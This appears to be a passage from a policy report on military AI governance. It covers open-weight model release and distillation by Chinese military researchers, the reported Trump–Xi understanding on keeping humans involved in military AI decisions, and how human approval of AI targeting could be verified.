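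The delay matters more where attackers and defenders are racing each other. The House Homeland Security Committee gives the example of Mythos Preview, a model that its American developer considered too dangerous for general release. Five months later, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore gave defenders about five months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

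The gap could also widen. The Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, armies elsewhere would have to rely on models like Ergo, and by Raschka's measure their delay would roughly double. China's own army would presumably still have access to the new models.

Others can also copy some of a closed model's abilities by training on its answers. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training their own systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. This technique, called distillation, produces smaller, specialised models that can run locally, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems*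 (2026). The supplier has a chance to notice because it receives the questions, but the House committees say major Chinese developers have hidden behind proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

### Should developers publish their weights?

The case against publishing a model is that the supplier, the only party that could refuse a military customer, permanently loses the power to do so. A refusal might otherwise be a serious obstacle for an army that cannot train a good model itself.

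Khlaaf and colleagues say the claim that restricting publication protects national security is unsubstantiated. They argue that adversaries can copy a model's behaviour from its answers alone (distillation), and that the commercial models underlying military ones are publicly accessible whether open or closed. The Chinese papers on distillation support the first point. But distillation takes work, the copy may be worse than the original, and the supplier can close accounts it catches doing it. Downloading the weights avoids these problems, so keeping the weights private still preserves some control.

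Publishing a model helps verification because every party can examine the same model, a benefit this debate tends to overlook. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology identified Zhipu's model as the most capable open-weight model yet at cyberattacks. Two rivals could go further and run the same tests on the same weights, measuring, for instance, how often a model mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. Neither would have to trust the other's figures, though they might still disagree about how many mistakes to tolerate.

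An open model would also simplify the sealed facility that Cankaya proposes, where a rival's computers re-run a sample of the host's requests. The host of a closed model has to bring its secret weights near those computers, but a rival already has an open model's weights, so only the requests need protection. The ChatBIT researchers' choice of military records suggests that an army would want to fine-tune its copy on secret data. Once it did, this advantage would disappear, and tests of the public version would be an unreliable guide to the military one.

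Supporters of open models also stress independence. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) presents them as technology that users own instead of rent, and reports that Washington debated a ban this summer but decided against it. More than 30 companies formed an alliance in July to defend access to open models, according to Kelley's *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*. Independence has an appeal for armed forces because no supplier can remotely disable a model that an army runs on its own isolated machines.

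The House committees see the opposite danger, which is dependence on Chinese suppliers. They compare Chinese models to the Huawei network equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later created a $5 billion programme to replace. A company that builds its products around Qwen may find switching slow and come to rely on Alibaba for new versions. The warning is fair for future versions, but the copy the company already has will keep working whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides.

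The loss of supplier control matters less for an agreement between the United States and China than for limits meant to cover other countries' armed forces. The United States and China each have their own developers, and neither would accept the other's supplier as a monitor. Other countries' armed forces might have to buy access from a few American or Chinese companies if they could not download models.

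The best time to decide whether a model is too dangerous to publish is before its release. CNAS wants the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of release. By June 2026 the department had published only three, each weeks or months late. Faster assessments would help defenders prepare, but no one could recall the copies that people had already downloaded.

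## The Trump–Xi understanding on human control of military AI

Export licences and supplier contracts do little to control a model that an army has already downloaded. A promise between governments about how their armies make decisions could still apply, because it doesn't depend on where the model came from. The United States and China may have made such a promise in November 2026. President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government has published a text of this agreement.

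### What Bessent and Beijing each reported

During the interview, Bessent described the understanding in three ways that would allow very different things. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

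| | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | No autonomy in "major military actions" | No major operation "launched" without a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile automatically | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| A general orders a campaign, and drones then choose each target alone | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
| A system starts a large cyberattack that nobody ordered | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

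The first version is probably broader than Bessent meant, because both navies already have guns that can fire at missiles automatically. It would also commit the United States to more than the Pentagon would promise Anthropic in February, when it rejected a contract term against fully autonomous weapons.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but the account doesn't mention military decisions. It also attributes the remark to Xi alone, although it says both sides agreed on an action plan for the wider relationship. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах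 безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

Bessent had reason to describe the agreement in strong terms because he counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. But inventing it would have risked a public denial from Beijing, and the agreement fits what Chinese officials say elsewhere. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

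The leaders probably discussed the subject and agreed on a general principle. It is much less certain that Xi accepted any of Bessent's three sentences, or that anyone in either army has received new orders because of them. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

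### From nuclear weapons to all military decisions

The two countries had already made a narrower promise in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares that statement with the more recent ones. The 2024 statement covers a single decision, which very few people can make and nobody has made since 1945.

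Even so, the governments had no agreed way to verify the promise. A year later, a commentary in Breaking Defense (2025) was still suggesting that Trump and Xi tell their officials to work out how to implement and verify it. The promise also allows AI in the steps leading up to the decision. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. A president who relies on a model to sort radar warnings still makes the decision, but the model affects what the president believes is happening.

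Talks about AI in general moved slowly. According to CNAS (2026), China raised the subject when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but they did not discuss it in depth. In May 2026 they agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists two results on AI from Xi's visit to Washington that September: the dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

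Lonergan notes that China's statement in September already said AI must stay under human control. Xi's remark in Shenzhen repeated that line, so it is weak evidence of a new promise about military decisions.

The two governments also use different names for the technology. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but Xinhua's list uses "AI". If a written rule used the American term, an army could argue that the rule did not cover a small model choosing targets on a drone, because the model was not super intelligent.

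### Turning "involved" into claims that inspectors could test

"Involved" could describe an officer who plans a strike herself or one who watches a screen while a machine carries it out. To test the promise, an inspector would have to split it into narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers this decision | Doctrine, orders and lists of weapons | Foreign analysts can read what an army publishes; only the army has the rest |
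| A person must approve it | The software between the model and the weapon, and a record of each approval | The army, or an inspector with access to both |
| The person has enough time | The times of each recommendation and approval | The army; a rival can make a rough estimate from the pace of attacks |
| The person sees the relevant information | The approval screen, and tests with deliberate errors | The army, or both sides in an exercise with invented data |
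| Nothing happens if the person does nothing | A test in which the operator does not respond | The army, or an inspector with access; a rival might find out in wartime by jamming the radio link |

A rival watching from outside could disprove human approval more easily than confirm it. If a weapon fires at a new target half a second after the target appears, nobody considered that target. But a delay of a minute would not prove that somebody did, because the software could be programmed to wait.

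The pace of attacks is also hard to interpret, because a rival probably can't tell how many officers are approving them. Suppose it counts 900 strikes in a day. If 30 officers each spend ten hours approving strikes, they have 20 minutes for each one, but three officers working the same hours would have only two minutes.

The hardest claim to test is that the officer understands what she is approving. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* lists the erosion of human oversight among the risks of using AI for targeting, and an officer who has seen a model be right a hundred times may well stop checking. An army could measure this by slipping 50 deliberately wrong recommendations into an exercise. If its officers approved all 50, it could be 95 per cent confident that they catch fewer than 6 per cent of such errors, and that their approval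 is a formality. The army has its own reasons to run this test, since wrong targets waste weapons and kill the wrong people, but it would be reluctant to show a rival the results because they would reveal which mistakes its officers miss.

The last claim is the easiest to test because the inspector doesn't have to judge what the officer was thinking. The operator doesn't touch the controls, and the inspector sees whether anything fires.

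### One model in two headquarters

Two headquarters can run models with identical weights while only one follows the rule. Suppose each model recommends 60 targets in ten minutes, and an officer needs a minute to consider each one. At the first headquarters, no strike goes ahead until the officer approves it, so she considers ten targets and the other 50 wait. At the second, each strike goes ahead after a minute unless the officer objects, so he considers ten targets while about 50 strikes go ahead that nobody has looked at.

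Both headquarters might comply with Bessent's looser wording, because each has an officer who is "involved". Only the first would comply with a rule that a person must approve each strike. The two headquarters differ by one setting in the software around the model.

Attestation could show that both headquarters ran an approved model and could also cover the software that contains the setting. But an army could change the setting in seconds once a war began, and a signed report would not show whether the officer read anything before pressing the button.

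A third headquarters might use the same model only to schedule fuel deliveries. Counting fuel schedules as military decisions would require a person to be involved in thousands of trivial steps, but excluding them from the rule would leave out decisions that could determine which units can attack.

### Hotlines, definitions and incident reviews

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September were confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they came with no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that are meant to prevent accidental escalation by making rivals less opaque to each other and helping them communicate.

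*Advancing human control of military AI*, published in September by the American think tank Brookings, contains more specific proposals by an American and a Chinese author. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and to protect energy, finance and healthcare. Both have taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Neither government had publicly endorsed their proposals when AsiaOne reported them.

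These rules are clearer than Bessent's wording because they name the decisions they cover. Sisson's rule also requires a human to start the attack, not just to be involved in it. The rules would still be hard to verify, because a country that finds hostile code in its nuclear command network may struggle to tell who sent it, let alone whether a person approved it.

Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Experts in the unofficial dialogue have started defining terms. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) came out of a plan for two parallel lists, one American and one Chinese, to help each side understand what the other means. But the experts had not agreed on a common glossary by October 2025, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust*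 (2025), and "meaningful human control" was missing from the American terms.

Official positions also differ. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not specify how much is appropriate. China has said at UN talks that one characteristic of unacceptable autonomous weapons is that nobody can stop them once they have started. By that standard, the second headquarters might be acceptable, because its officer can object.

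Jiang's proposed military hotline addresses a different problem. One country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. Officials could call to explain that the operation was an accident or that they were still investigating it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline is useful. Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the "spy balloon" in February 2023, and she says that China's leaders may need days to decide how to respond. An automated exchange could be over in minutes. The two governments could reduce the delay by authorising duty officers in advance to send a few standard messages, such as "we did not order this".

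But the recipient might not believe such a message. Suppose a government would send it in 95 per cent of real accidents, but also in 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, to delay the response. A recipient who had thought an accident and an attack equally likely would then put the chance of an accident at only 61 per cent. If the sender also explained how to block the program, which it might do in 80 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks, the recipient's estimate would rise to 94 per cent. The incident channel would therefore be more useful if the governments decided beforehand which technical details to share.

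CNAS suggests moving talks on AI in nuclear operations to working-level experts. Exchanges on doctrine could show which decisions each military reserves for people, but not whether its units follow the doctrine. In a joint exercise, officers from both countries could try out an approval screen with invented targets. Each side would learn how the other interprets the understanding on human control, but not how its real systems work.

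Incident reviews could provide evidence about actual conduct. Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, American and Soviet naval officers met every year to go over dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. In a similar review for AI, officers could ask whether a person had approved a particular action. But the record of that approval would exist only on one side's computers, so the other side could not check it against its own observations, as the navies could.

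### The value of a promise that nobody can check

Unverified promises have sometimes worked. In autumn 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that his country would withdraw many of its short-range nuclear weapons. They arranged no inspections, but both countries withdrew thousands of weapons. American officials later doubted that Russia had done everything it promised. Other such promises have failed. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972.

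Part of the difference is that in 1991 both governments had their own reasons to pull the weapons back. An unverified promise is most reliable when each side would want to keep it whatever the other did. Human control of nuclear weapons nearly meets that condition, since no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war. Promises about cyber defence and drone combat are harder to rely on, because the side that takes people out of the process can react faster. Both governments are also wary of restraint in general. Trump has warned that broad limits could give China an advantage, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026).

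The best argument for the promise is that people can appeal to it. An American diplomat could ask how a new Chinese drone command system keeps officers involved without accusing anyone of a violation. A military lawyer in either country could cite the promise against a plan for automatic strikes. A written treaty also looks unlikely for now. Both countries declined to join a declaration at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, told a Beijing audience that a global convention was unrealistic in the current climate, but that countries broadly agreed on human control over the use of force, the South China Morning Post reported. Because of that broad agreement, the promise is easy to make and is weak evidence that either military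 will change its behavior.

The main argument against the promise is that it could create false confidence. The two leaders also agreed in Beijing on "strategic stability", a phrase their governments define differently, according to CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. If the governments also defined human control differently, each might think the other had accepted its definition, and then treat the other's normal practice as a breach.

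The promise could also make accidents more dangerous. If Beijing believed that an American always approves a major attack, it would be more likely to mistake a malfunction in an American system for a deliberate attack, and less likely to believe a hotline message that it was an accident. The two governments should therefore use the incident channel to acknowledge that human control can fail even when both intend to keep it.

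The more each side relies on the promise, the more harm false confidence could do. Washington does not seem to rely on it much. In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The promise has probably changed few military plans so far, which limits both its benefits and its dangers. It is still worth having, as long as neither side mistakes it for a real constraint on the other's forces.

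Both governments could, with little effort, improve the understanding by publishing the same sentence in English and Chinese, stating which decisions it covers and whether a strike can go ahead if the officer does nothing. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
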